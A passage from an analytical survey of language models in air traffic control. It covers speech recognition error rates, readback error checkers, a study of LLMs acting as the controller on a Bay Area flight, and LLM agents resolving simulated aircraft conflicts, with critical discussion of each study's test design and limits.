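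*Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (Chung, 2026) describes a fine-tuned speech LLM, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, that correctly identified whether the speaker was a pilot or a controller 96.6% of the time. The lowest error rates on real radio calls come from older work by HAAWAII, a European research project. *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* (Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues, 2022) reports the project's results for London and Icelandic airspace.

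| Study | Recogniser | Speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mekerishvili | General Whisper | Dutch simulator | 34.8% |
| Mekerishvili | Fine-tuned Whisper | Dutch simulator | 14.6% |
| *ATCCaps* | Fine-tuned Whisper | *ATCCaps* test recordings | 14.9% |
| *ATCCaps* | Fine-tuned Whisper | Real calls, Czech accents | 20.0% |
| Chung | Fine-tuned speech LLM | Real calls, Czech accents | 16.7% |
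| Chung | Fine-tuned speech LLM | Simulated controller speech | 1.2% |
| Helmke and colleagues | HAAWAII recogniser | London: controllers / pilots | 2.8% / 7.1% |
| Helmke and colleagues | HAAWAII recogniser | Iceland: controllers / pilots | 2.9% / 10.4% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. Chung, for instance, left out Czech calls of fewer than four words. Still, the table shows that clean, simulated speech is much easier to transcribe than real radio speech, and that pilots are harder to transcribe than controllers. Pilots shorten their phrases and their transmissions are noisier. This makes readback checking harder, because the pilot's reply is the part that has to be checked.

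Small differences in these rates matter a lot over a whole instruction. If errors fell independently on each word, a 12-word call would have no errors about 69% of the time at a 3% error rate, 15% of the time at 14.6%, and less than 1% of the time at 34.8%. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult calls, so the actual shares of error-free calls will be higher, but their order would be the same.

Mekerishvili also tested the next stage, using about 500 instructions and Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The prompt included five worked examples and background information such as the callsigns of nearby flights. When answers with the right meaning counted as correct, the model achieved an F1 of 0.95 on human transcripts and 0.86 on those from the fine-tuned recogniser. When only exact matches counted, it achieved 0.91 on human transcripts and 0.70 on those from general Whisper.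 So an adapted recogniser clearly helps, but even a poor one need not reduce accuracy as sharply as at Changi if the language model is stronger and has some context.

Among the remaining errors, Llama turned "KLM one triple nine" into KLM139 instead of KLM1999. It also changed the frequency 123.705 to 123.770, though nothing in the transcript explained the change, and got the waypoint OMELO wrong all three times it came up. Another error came from the recogniser, which transcribed "direct RAVLO", an instruction to fly to a waypoint, as "to the right hello". Mekerishvili suggests checking the output against lists of valid callsigns and waypoints, and against the words in the transcript. This would catch KLM139, which was not among the nearby flights, but not a mistake that produced the callsign of another aircraft on the frequency.

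Examples and fine-tuning also help models with clean transcripts. In tests by Chang, Pham and colleagues, adding rules and worked examples to the prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's strict score from 0.41 to 0.61. Fine-tuning raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, from 0.03 to 0.60. Their training method gave extra weight to critical words such as altitudes and callsigns. On Qwen3-8B, another small model, it scored 0.58, against 0.40 for ordinary fine-tuning. Much of the weakness in the Changi results therefore comes from using the models without preparation. Even with preparation, these models still get about four calls in ten at least partly wrong, far too many for a controller to rely on them.

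### Checking readbacks

A readback checker extracts the same items from the controller's instruction and the pilot's readback and compares them. In one of Chung's examples, a controller clears an aircraft to descend to flight level 110, the pilot reads back 130, and the system extracts both levels and finds the mismatch. The check takes three model calls and about 2.4 seconds. Chung demonstrates it on chosen examples and does not report how many errors it would catch in a day's traffic. When Chung tested the extraction step on 56 radio calls, the system got every item right in 21 of them, although some of the other 35 failed only because of inconsistent labels in the test data.

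Helmke and colleagues ran their checker on 7.7 hours of recordings of ordinary traffic from the Icelandic control room. The recordings contained about 2,200 exchanges, 87 of them with an incorrect or missing readback. The best version, which combined hand-written rules with a small language model, detected 71 of the 87, or 82%. It also raised 145 false alarms, so about two out of three alerts were wrong.

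The main reason is that readback errors are rare. Helmke and colleagues give the example of 1,000 exchanges with 20 errors. A checker that classifies 85% of exchanges correctly makes 150 mistakes, and if most of these are false alarms, they outnumber the real errors. Suppose a better checker catches 16 of the 20 errors. At least half its alerts will be genuine only if it wrongly flags no more than 16 of the 980 correct readbacks, or 1.6%. The Icelandic checker wrongly flagged about 7%.

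Even when perfect human transcripts replaced speech recognition, 58% of the alerts were false, because the software often misinterpreted what the words meant. When people also supplied the meaning, the figure fell to 18%. Current LLMs might be better at interpreting the words, which was the weakest step in 2022.

Tests with a large share of errors can make a checker look much better than it is. Six Icelandic controllers also acted out 76 exchanges, 51 of which contained a deliberate error. The checker again caught 82% of the errors, but this time only 13% of its alerts were false. It wrongly flagged six of the 25 correct readbacks, or 24%, a much higher share than in the real traffic. These mistakes made up a small share of the alerts because the test included so few correct readbacks.

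This matters for the newer results with LLMs, which also come from test sets full of errors. In *SCOPE*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a checker around the open model Qwen3-14B and tested it on 1,140 exchanges from Chinese airspace. They used human transcripts and made most of the faulty readbacks by altering correct ones. The model sorted 43% of the exchanges correctly from written instructions alone, and 91% when it was also given retrieved examples and a suggested answer from a small specialised classifier. The classifier alone reached 87%, so the LLM added only about four percentage points overall, but it was much better at recognising wrong values that the classifier had accepted. A faster version took 3.17 seconds per exchange and was 88% accurate. That is probably quick enough to be useful, though speech recognition would add to the delay.

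Chang, Pham and colleagues also tested models on 1,000 constructed readbacks, 700 of them wrong. Without examples or fine-tuning, six models judged between 71% and 79% correctly, not much better than the 70% a program would score by rejecting every readback. Three small models reached 93% to 95% after fine-tuning. They still had most trouble with conditions, as when a pilot reads back "climb to flight level 350" but leaves out "after RIVER". The level is right, but the aircraft may climb too early. The researchers warn against treating these results as evidence that a system is ready for use.

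It is also unclear how many errors a checker would catch that controllers miss. Helmke and colleagues compare their 82% favourably with American studies from the 1990s, in which tower and approach controllers noticed 63% and 50% of readback errors. But the Icelandic recordings came from en-route control, where another of those studies found that controllers caught 90%. A checker could still help by catching some of the rest, if controllers had not learned to ignore it. Many alerts would not be worth raising. About half of the 87 Icelandic cases were missing readbacks, and a pilot who repeats the wrong frequency will often sort it out without help, although a left turn read back in place of a right turn needs correcting immediately.

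None of these tests showed alerts to a controller handling live traffic. Deng and colleagues describe HAAWAII as a deployment, but its researchers tested the checker on recordings and staged exchanges. Building it into a controller's workstation was left as the next step.

The technology is safer to use in training simulators, where a misunderstood instruction affects only simulated aircraft. Students normally talk to people who play the pilots. *ASTRA* (2026) describes a simulator that automates this role, and the training company UFA is adding AI features to its voice system, according to Halldale's *AI Voice Technology Enhances Air Traffic Simulation*. *A Virtual Simulation-Pilot Agent for Training of Air Traffic Controllers* (2023) proposes having the software make deliberate readback errors, such as answering "turning left" to an instruction to turn right, so that students can practise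 catching them.

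## Speaking to pilots as the controller

When software speaks as the controller, its mistakes go straight to a pilot, who will normally act on them within seconds, whereas software that misunderstands a radio call may show the controller wrong information on a screen. In the most detailed test of language models in this role, published in August 2026, Ghazanfari and colleagues had nine models play the controller for a real flight and compared each reply with what the real controllers had said.

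### A flight around San Francisco Bay

The flight was a sightseeing tour in a light Cessna, callsign 715 Mike Tango. It left Palo Alto, flew past San Carlos and San Francisco International to Oakland and Hayward, and returned to Palo Alto. The pilot spoke to ground, tower and approach controllers. The researchers transcribed a recording of the conversation and divided it into 36 turns, each with a pilot's call and the controller's reply.

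They gave a model the pilot's first call, saved its reply, and then gave it the next call together with the conversation so far. This continued until the model had answered all 36 calls. The researchers varied three things:

- The prompt, meaning the model's standing instructions. There were five, ranging from a few lines that assigned the role to a long script of required replies.
- A worked example. In half of the conversations, the prompt also included the transcript of a different flight, which one of the researchers had flown from Reid-Hillview, another airport in the area.
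- The history. In half of the conversations, the model saw its own earlier replies, as it would in real use. In the other half, it saw what the real controllers had said, so its mistakes could not affect later turns.

Three runs of each combination produced 540 conversations and 19,440 replies. Three of the models were commercial (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6). The other six were older open models with 7 to 47 billion parameters.

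### Why word overlap is a poor guide to correctness

The main automatic measure was ROUGE-L, which scores how many words two texts share in the same order, from 0 for none to 1 for identical wording. It equals twice the length of the longest shared sequence of words, divided by the total number of words in both texts. The best average was 0.31, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the worked example and the real controllers' history. With its own history instead, Claude scored 0.275, still the highest of the nine.

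These numbers are low, but a controller can often answer a call correctly in several ways. Turn 34 is a good example. The pilot, already cleared to use the runway at Palo Alto, tells the tower that this landing will be a full stop. The real controller acknowledged this and described where the aircraft ahead was. Three of the models answered as follows:

| Model | Reply, after the callsign | ROUGE-L | Expert's mark for phraseology | Expert's mark for correctness |
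|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | "runway 31 cleared to land" | 0.34 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | "taxi to the run-up via zulu" | 0.39 | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Frequency closed, contact ground on 121.2 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

Ghazanfari and colleagues report the second and third overlap scores, and the formula gives 0.34 for the first. So the highest score went to a reply that told a flying aircraft to taxi to the area where pilots test their engines before take-off. That reply and the real one share the callsign and the words "to" and "the". The taxi instruction also appears in the worked example from Reid-Hillview, so Gemma probably copied it.

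Because of this problem, the researchers also used another model, GPT-5.5, as a judge. It rated replies from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, with the real controller's reply as one example of a correct answer. Rating every reply would have cost too much, so the judge rated only the 25 closest to the real wording from each combination of model, prompt, example and history, 4,500 in total. A human expert then rated 180 of these.

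ROUGE-L was useful for ranking models, since its ranking correlated at 0.93 with the judge's. For single replies, the correlation was only about 0.5.

### Sounding right and being right

On average, the judge gave the models about 4.1 out of 5 for both proper callsign use and brevity, but only 2.1 for operational correctness, which means giving the right instruction for the situation. All nine models showed this gap.

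| Model | Callsign | Brevity | Nothing invented | Correctness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.24 | 4.78 | 3.77 | 2.86 | 3.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.35 | 4.75 | 3.31 | 2.68 | 2.95 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.15 | 4.61 | 3.20 | 2.57 | 2.82 |
| Average of six open models | 4.07 | 3.77 | 2.24 | 1.74 | 1.91 |

The commercial models were clearly better, but GPT-5.4 scored more than a point lower for correctness than for callsigns. Size made little difference among the open models. Qwen2.5 had about the same overlap with 7 billion parameters as with 32 billion. Mixtral, the largest, did worst on every measure, partly because it often wrote explanations instead of radio calls.

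The worked example improved the models' style but not their correctness. It raised ROUGE-L for eight of the nine models, by 0.016 on average, but the judge's overall rating rose by 0.036, which is indistinguishable from no effect. This is probably because a transcript of another flight shows a model how controllers talk but not what the current aircraft needs.

The models lacked some information that no prompt could have given them. When the pilot asked Hayward tower for a practice landing, the real controller advised against it because flocks of birds were on both runways. The models could not have known about the birds, or about the other aircraft that the real controllers kept pointing out, because they had no view of the runway, radar picture or weather reports.

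The low correctness scores therefore reflect both missing data and poor judgement. To separate the two, researchers would have to give a model everything the controller could see. Ghazanfari and colleagues also think that further progress depends on connecting models to live data. But missing data does not explain every failure, because a pilot's report of being in the landing circuit is enough to establish, without radar, that the aircraft is in the air.

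### What stricter prompts did

The researchers expected more detailed instructions to help somewhat. A pilot reviewed the output from the first three prompts and picked out incorrect or invented calls, and the researchers added rules based on these errors to the last two prompts. The table shows the average ROUGE-L with the worked example included.

| Prompt | What it adds | Model's own history | Real history |
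|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The controller's role | 0.244 | 0.244 |
| 2 | Airport, runway and local frequencies | 0.243 | 0.230 |
| 3 | Priorities: safety, separation, then traffic flow | 0.243 | 0.224 |
| 4 | Strict rules, allowed frequencies and examples of mistakes | 0.216 | 0.238 |
| 5 | Required replies to particular calls | 0.159 | 0.224 |

With its own history, the average model did 35% worse under the fifth prompt than under the first. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that prompting soon stops improving results, and that adding further constraints then makes them worse.

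The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the comparison measures similarity to the real replies. The fourth and fifth prompts forbid the models to give altimeter settings, weather, or traffic that the pilot has not mentioned. Real controllers gave such details throughout the flight. A model without live data is right to leave them out, but this lowers its overlap score. The fourth prompt's slightly lower score may therefore not mean that its replies were worse.

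The full text of the fifth prompt shows a more serious problem. It lists 31 kinds of pilot call with a reply for each, and for 15 of them the required reply is "Roger", which only means the controller has received the message. The prompt also contradicts itself. After the pilot confirms an "ident", which makes the aircraft stand out on radar, one rule requires "Roger" and another requires a clearance through the airspace around San Francisco International. The poor result is therefore evidence against a long and partly wrong script, not necessarily against strict instructions in general.

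Other research suggests that long lists of rules can reduce performance even when every rule is sensible. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) reports that two models followed individual requirements 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements in one prompt, the figure fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) reports that performance dropped substantially when researchers added constraints to tasks that models had already solved, even though the models' own correct answers already met those constraints.

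A developer who wants a model to use only approved frequencies should probably have an ordinary program check each reply against the approved list, as Mekerishvili suggests for callsigns and waypoints.

### The "Roger" loop

The fifth prompt also led to the study's most striking failure. Ghazanfari and colleagues illustrate it with turn 24, where the aircraft is leaving Oakland's area and needs to switch to Hayward tower. A model that had already been answering "Roger" did so again and missed the handoff. The steps leading up to this point explain how it can happen:

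1. At turn 22, the pilot reads back an instruction to follow a freeway at or above 1,500 feet. The real controller then warned of a helicopter a mile ahead. Under the fifth prompt, the required reply is "Roger".
2. At turn 23, the pilot is looking for the helicopter. The real controller replied that it was no longer a concern and allowed a descent to 1,400 feet or below. The required reply is again "Roger".
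3. At turn 24, the pilot reads back the new altitude limit. The real controller ended the radar service, told the pilot to keep the same transponder code, and handed the aircraft over to Hayward tower. The required reply is still "Roger".

Each "Roger" also becomes part of the context for the next reply. A model that followed the script would have said "Roger" eight or nine times before turn 22, and it is more likely to say it again when nearly all of the controller's earlier replies were "Roger".

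On a real flight, the missed handoff would leave the pilot approaching Hayward while still on Oakland's frequency. The pilot would probably ask what to do, but might have to wait to ask if the frequency were busy.

When the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with the real controllers' words, the model got turn 24 right. Its reply included the name Hayward, an instruction to keep the code, and the correct frequency, 120.2. Using the controllers' words as history raised ROUGE-L under the fifth prompt by an average of 0.057 across all nine models, which recovered most of the loss. When the history contained the models' own replies, their average similarity began to fall within the first ten turns and never recovered.

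*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in a much simpler task. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. To test whether old mistakes caused new ones, they planted wrong totals in the models' earlier answers. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models were almost perfect when the history was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors.

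Even without this effect, the chance of at least one error grows with each turn of a conversation, as it does with each word of a radio call. If mistakes are independent, a model that gets 99% of its replies right would complete all 36 turns without an error about 70% of the time, and one that gets 95% right would do so about 16% of the time.

The loop at turn 24 may not have come mainly from the model repeating its own mistakes. The script required "Roger" at that point whatever had come before, so the model with the real history gave the right answer by departing from its instructions. The real controllers' replies may have served as examples that outweighed a bad rule. Under the first three prompts, ROUGE-L was about the same throughout the flight whether the history contained the model's own replies or the real controllers'. The study therefore shows that errors can build up in a dialogue,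 but not that they always do. Rerunning the fifth prompt without its unnecessary "Rogers" would help show how much of the loop came from the script.

More recent work also finds mixed effects. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed conversations on six kinds of task, such as coding and mathematics, after replacing the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". The average score rose slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. On tasks with a simple right or wrong answer, the replacement corrected 303 of 595 wrong answers but made 195 of 1,329 right answers wrong. A model can evidently still give a useful answer after a history full of bare acknowledgements, which is another reason to suspect the script.

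A model acting as the controller cannot safely delete its old replies, because they include clearances that pilots are still following. A safer design would keep the current clearances as data outside the conversation and give the model an up-to-date list at every turn.

### Correct history and invented weather

When models saw the real controllers' replies in the history, the judge's average rating for inventing nothing fell from 2.9 to 2.4, a drawback that the overlap scores do not reflect. The judge's overall rating also fell slightly, although that change could be due to chance.

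The real replies contained altimeter settings, winds and the code letters of recorded airport information. The models learned from these replies to include such details but had no data for them, so they made up the values.

An invented altimeter setting is dangerous because it sounds routine. American pilots set their altimeters to the local air pressure in inches of mercury, and an error of 0.1 inches shifts the reading by about 100 feet. The real setting at San Francisco was 29.93. If a model had output 30.13 and the pilot had used it, the aircraft would have flown about 200 feet lower than its altimeter showed.

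This matters for drafting routine calls for a human controller to approve, one of the uses that Ghazanfari and colleagues recommend. If the controller corrects every draft before transmitting it, the model's history will consist of correct calls, much as in the real-history condition. That should prevent a loop, but it could also encourage the model to add plausible numbers. A drafting tool would therefore need the actual weather data and a check that every number in a draft comes from that data. The controller would still have to read each draft carefully, which is harder when the wording is fluent.

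### How much weight the scores can bear

On the 180 replies they both rated, the human expert gave higher scores than the AI judge, averaging 3.91 overall and 3.79 for correctness, compared with the judge's 3.12 and 2.89. Both rated correctness the weakest of the seven areas and callsigns the strongest.

The expert's 3.79 comes from a sample that was better than the full set of replies, so it should not be read as a more accurate estimate of the 2.1 average. Half of the 180 replies in the sample came from those the judge had rated 4 or 5. The judge's overall average was 3.12 on this sample but only about 2.3 across all 4,500 replies. Those 4,500 were the replies closest to the real wording, so even the judge's scores describe the models at their best.

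Only one expert rated the replies, and that expert could also see the judge's scores while rating. This probably brought the two sets of scores closer together, so an independent expert might have disagreed with the judge more. The more generous rater is not necessarily the more accurate one. At turn 23, Gemma told the pilot about traffic inbound to "runway 31 left", which nobody had mentioned. The judge gave this reply 1 overall, while the expert gave it 5 on every criterion, including the one for not inventing information.

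The judge and two of the nine models are OpenAI products, so the judge may be biased towards a familiar style. It ranked GPT-5.4 above Claude Sonnet 4.6, while ROUGE-L ranked Claude higher. This disagreement does not prove bias, but a second judge from another company would have been a useful check.

Another limitation is that the pilot's calls came from a fixed transcript. If a model cleared the aircraft to use a runway covered in birds, the pilot would still thank the controller for the bird warning in the next call. After a missed handoff, the pilot would still confirm the switch to Hayward. Ghazanfari and colleagues believe that this makes early errors look less serious than they would be, since a real pilot would question them and the conversation would become more complicated. The transcript may also have helped the models, because the pilot's next line often reveals what the controller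 should have said. But a real pilot's question might also prompt a model to correct itself.

Finally, this was one flight in good weather. The pilot was flying under visual flight rules and so was largely responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft. The models never had to keep two airliners apart or manage several pilots on the same frequency. They also received accurate typed text, whereas a working system would sometimes get the pilot's words wrong.

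### Newer models and other dialogue tests

The commercial models in the test were recent in August but are now well behind the best ones. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*). Claude Sonnet 4.6 was released on 17 February and ranked fourth at the time on a broad index of AI capability. It has since dropped to 55th of 242 models, with 153 points against the leader's 173 (Epoch AI, *Claude Sonnet 4.6*). No published study appears to have tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 as a controller talking to pilots.

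The test probably did not show GPT-5.4 at its best either. The researchers set a sampling temperature for every model, and GPT-5.4 accepts one only when its reasoning is switched off, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*. GPT-5.4 must therefore have answered without reasoning.

When Sinha and colleagues let Qwen3 models reason before answering, planted errors no longer reduced their accuracy, even when every earlier answer was wrong. A current model with reasoning switched on may well avoid the "Roger" loop. But it would take longer to reply, and the slowest model in the test already took a median of 1.74 seconds per reply, not counting speech recognition or synthesis. Reasoning also cannot reveal a helicopter that is missing from the model's data.

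Newer models still perform worse when information arrives in pieces. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models and found that their performance fell by 39% on average when users revealed a task over several turns instead of all at once. When Li and colleagues ran the same kind of test on five models, GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest drop, at 0.137 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Qwen3-14B had the largest, at 0.224. Grok 4.5 scored best on complete instructions but did not have the smallest drop. None of these tasks involved aircraft, but the results suggest that a good score on single questions is not enough to predict how a model will handle a whole flight.

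Tests of AI controllers that include live traffic have mostly left out radio communication. Carvell and colleagues, for example, had their AI agents choose from a fixed set of text commands, and several agents could issue commands at the same moment. Their assessment did not cover standard phraseology, readback checks or transfers to the next frequency, all of which a working controller handles on nearly every flight.

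For now, this technology is more practical in simulators, as is speech recognition. Halldale's *AI-Powered ATC Integration Coming to Flight Simulators* reports that the manufacturer ELITE is developing an AI controller for its flight simulators.

In *ASTRA*, the training simulator for controllers, the AI plays neighbouring controllers as well as pilots. Its software turns the trainee's instruction into structured data, such as a callsign and a target level, then uses the same data to write the spoken reply and move the simulated aircraft. A system that speaks as the controller could work similarly, with separate software choosing the instruction from live traffic data and the language model only putting it into words.

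## Resolving conflicts between aircraft

Controllers have more time to resolve a conflict than to answer a radio call, but the solution depends on exact distances, speeds and levels. A language model can get one of these wrong in an otherwise sensible plan.

### The geometry of a conflict

Suppose Skyline 214 is flying north at flight level 340 and another airliner is flying east at the same level. Both are flying at 480 knots, or 8 NM a minute, and their tracks cross at right angles. The eastbound aircraft is 40 NM from the crossing point and Skyline 214 is 44 NM from it. They are still almost 60 NM apart, so their current distance does not indicate a problem.

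After t minutes, the aircraft have 40 − 8t and 44 − 8t miles left to the crossing point. By Pythagoras, the distance between them is

d = √((40 − 8t)² + (44 − 8t)²)

The two aircraft are closest after 5.25 minutes, when the eastbound aircraft is 2 NM past the crossing point and Skyline 214 is 2 NM short of it. They are then 2.8 NM apart, below the separation minimum of 5 NM, so they are in conflict. If nobody acts, they will lose separation after about 4 minutes 53 seconds and stay less than 5 NM apart for 44 seconds.

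If a program misreads 44 as 54, the same formula gives a closest distance of 9.9 NM, and the program raises no alarm. A controller who checked only the arithmetic would find no error. Ordinary conflict-detection software takes positions straight from the surveillance data, but an LLM that receives the traffic as text has to reproduce many such numbers exactly as it reasons. The number of pairs it has to check also rises with traffic, from six for four aircraft to 435 for 30.

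### Changing level or changing heading

A controller could solve this conflict by clearing Skyline 214 down to flight level 330, provided that no other aircraft needs that level. At 1,500 feet a minute, the descent takes 40 seconds, and Skyline 214 can then pass directly beneath the eastbound airliner. Afterwards, the controller can clear it back up to 340. If that clearance comes late, Skyline 214 is still on its planned route and separated from the eastbound airliner.

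A turn would work too. If Skyline 214 turns left by 10 degrees now, it passes behind the other aircraft with 8 NM to spare (ignoring the few seconds the turn takes). But it then moves another 1.4 NM from its route every minute until the controller turns it back. If the controller does this late, the aircraft could enter a neighbouring sector or head towards traffic that would never have come near its original path.

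In this example, the level change is safer than the turn if the controller is late giving either the first instruction or the next one. The same 10-degree turn leaves only 5.0 NM of separation if the controller waits three minutes to give it, and about 4 NM after four minutes. A descent given at four minutes could still work, but barely, because the crew would have 53 seconds to respond and complete it. A turn may be better if there is traffic at the levels above and below.

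*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes planning software that also flags conflicts that would arise if controllers lost radio contact.

### A language model connected to a simulator

In 2024, Abdulhak and colleagues made an early attempt to extend ChatATC from planning to keeping simulated aircraft apart. Later that year, Andriuškevičius and Sun (2024) reported a much fuller test in *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning*. They connected LLMs to BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator, and let the models resolve conflicts without human help.

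The model worked through tools, one of which listed every aircraft's position, heading, level and speed. Another listed each pair in conflict, with the time until their closest approach, their distance then and the time left before they lost separation. A third monitored the traffic for a chosen number of seconds, and a fourth sent commands to the simulator. In one example with three converging aircraft, the model requested the data, turned one aircraft to a heading of 225 degrees and checked again. A conflict remained, so it instructed a second aircraft to descend by 2,000 feet, checked once more and finished.

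The simulator therefore calculated that two aircraft would pass 2.8 NM apart, and the model only had to decide what to do about it. This is a sensible division of labour, but the results provide little evidence about whether an LLM can detect conflicts.

The fifth tool searched a set of records from past conflicts, which the researchers call an experience library. After a conflict, the model wrote a short description of it and sorted its commands by whether they had removed at least one conflicting pair, giving a reason for each judgement. It also removed the callsigns and changed absolute values into relative ones, so "descend to 18,000 feet" became "descend by 2,000 feet". When a new conflict came up, the tool searched cases with the same number of aircraft and the same formation for the most similar description, which gave the model a worked example to follow.

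Andriuškevičius and Sun tested GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, both released in spring 2024, on 120 scenarios with two, three or four aircraft. The aircraft approached head-on, at right angles, on parallel tracks or from several directions towards one point, and would have collided without intervention. Some set-ups used a single agent, while others divided the work among three: a planner that wrote a plan in ordinary language, an executor that turned it into commands, and a verifier that checked the result and wrote a new plan if necessary.

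| Model | Set-up | Resolved | Loss of separation | Near miss or collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One agent | 112 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | One agent with library | 119 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Three agents | 116 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | Three agents with library | 116 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B | One agent | 62 | 45 | 13 |
| Llama 3 70B | One agent with library | 91 | 23 | 6 |
| Llama 3 70B | Three agents | 115 | 3 | 2 |
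| Llama 3 70B | Three agents with library | 115 | 3 | 2 |

The best set-up resolved all but one scenario, while the weakest, Llama working alone, failed in almost half. Llama alone resolved about 40% of the scenarios in which some aircraft were climbing or descending, compared with about 60% of those in which all flew level. It struggled partly because a four-aircraft scenario could fill its whole context of 8,000 tokens. Dividing the work among three agents left each with less to read.

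The score of 119 may overstate the model's reliability. The library held 110 lessons out of a possible 120, all written by GPT-4o, so they appear to come from the same 120 scenarios used in the test. If so, the model may sometimes have looked up the solution to the conflict it was facing. Even without this problem, one failure in 120 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4.5%, which would be far too high for a control room.

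Small tests can be misleading. In a preliminary trial with 12 scenarios, Llama resolved every one at a temperature of 1.2, its best result at any temperature. On the full set of 120 scenarios, it resolved only 35 at that temperature, compared with 62 at 0.3.

### How the agents failed

Some failures were plain errors of reasoning. In one scenario, the Llama planner sent one aircraft to 15,500 feet and another to 16,000 feet. It correctly calculated the separation as 500 feet, but then wrote that this was "more than the required 2,000 ft". Andriuškevičius and Sun regard readable explanations as a main advantage of LLM agents. The explanation does make this mistake easy to spot, but someone has to read it before the command goes out.

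Other failures occurred when one agent passed instructions to another. A GPT-4o planner instructed that a descending aircraft maintain 27,800 feet, which required stopping the descent. The executor sent no command, apparently because it interpreted "maintain" as requiring no change, and the aircraft kept descending.

The verifier had trouble allowing for the time an instruction takes to carry out. In one case the planner had ordered a sensible level change of 4,000 feet, which takes a while to fly. The verifier detected that the conflict still existed and, without waiting, ordered a new plan that had two aircraft climbing towards each other. Controllers also have to decide whether an instruction has failed or just needs another half-minute, but they know roughly how fast each type of aircraft climbs.

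The researchers then changed the prompts to tell the executor to send "maintain" commands, ask the planner to specify how long the verifier should wait, and encourage the agents to combine turns with level changes. They reran each setup on the scenarios it had failed. A single GPT-4o agent without the library resolved all eight. Three GPT-4o agents with the library still failed two of four, and three Llama agents without the library still failed four of five.

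These reruns make the new prompts look better than the evidence supports. The researchers reran only the failures, so nobody knows whether the new prompts would have made any of the earlier successes fail. The models also ran at a temperature of 0.3, so a second attempt with the old prompt could have succeeded by chance.

### What the simulation left out

The agents' commands went straight into BlueSky and the simulated aircraft carried them out, so the tests included none of the delays or errors that can occur between a controller and a crew. On a real frequency, the controller may have to wait for a gap, the pilot has to hear the instruction and read it back correctly, and the crew then takes a few more seconds to act. If a pilot accepts "descend flight level three three zero" but sets 320, the aircraft is no longer following the plan that the model checked.

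The scenarios had no wind either. Wind changes an aircraft's speed over the ground, which determines when it reaches the crossing point. A headwind that slowed only the eastbound aircraft by 20 knots would delay it by about 13 seconds. In the example above, that would bring the two aircraft closer together, because Skyline 214 was due to arrive second.

Perhaps the study's most important omission was other traffic. With at most four aircraft, there was nearly always an empty level 2,000 feet above or below, and GPT-4o strongly favored level changes. A busy sector might have a dozen more aircraft, some already at the level the model chooses. Xue, Verma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Naturalistic Human-Machine Teaming with LLM Agents* that the study also includes little information about the quality of the solutions, such as how much extra distance they added.

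Processing time depended heavily on the hardware. Groq, a commercial host, processed Llama's input at about 38,500 tokens a second, compared with about 10 on the university's own computing cluster. On the cluster, a full four-aircraft prompt would have taken more than ten minutes to process, and Skyline 214 and the other airliner would have passed 2.8 NM apart well before then.

### Placing aircraft so that they do not meet

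Models have improved a great deal since then, and a test from August 2025 gives a better idea of how well they can plan in space and time. In *AirTrafficGen*, an LLM must place aircraft in a sector, as a scenario designer would, so that either none of them interact or a chosen number of pairs do. The model has no tool for calculating distances.

The software first simplifies the sector into points 20 NM apart along the permitted routes. For each aircraft, the model chooses a route, an entry time and one of two speeds. Fast aircraft reach the next point in one time step and slow aircraft in two. Two aircraft interact if they are at the same point at the same time, or if they swap points in a single step. An ordinary program then simulates the scenario and counts the interacting pairs, which gives an objective score.

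Each model had to produce scenarios without interactions for 2 to 30 aircraft, on ten invented sectors each time. The table gives the average number of interacting pairs for some of the models, so zero is a perfect score. The first row gives the result when a program placed the aircraft at random.

| Model | 5 aircraft | 10 aircraft | 20 aircraft | 30 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 0.6 | 2.9 | 12.2 | 28.4 |
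| Kimi K2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 9.6 | 20.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.7 | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| o3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Almost every model looks competent with five aircraft, and the differences only become obvious at 20 or 30, which is a good reason to be wary of any test that stops at four. GPT-5 made no mistakes at any traffic level, with its reasoning effort set to either low or high. The four best models in the table all reason at length before answering, but so does DeepSeek-R1, which did much worse.

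Given the same instructions and 30 aircraft each time, Gemini 2.5 Pro placed every aircraft without an interaction in one sector but failed in another. Its average of 0.9 interacting pairs out of a possible 435 can hide such a failure, and a controller who misses even one pair has had a loss of separation. When the researchers told Gemini which aircraft interacted, it corrected the scenario and passed.

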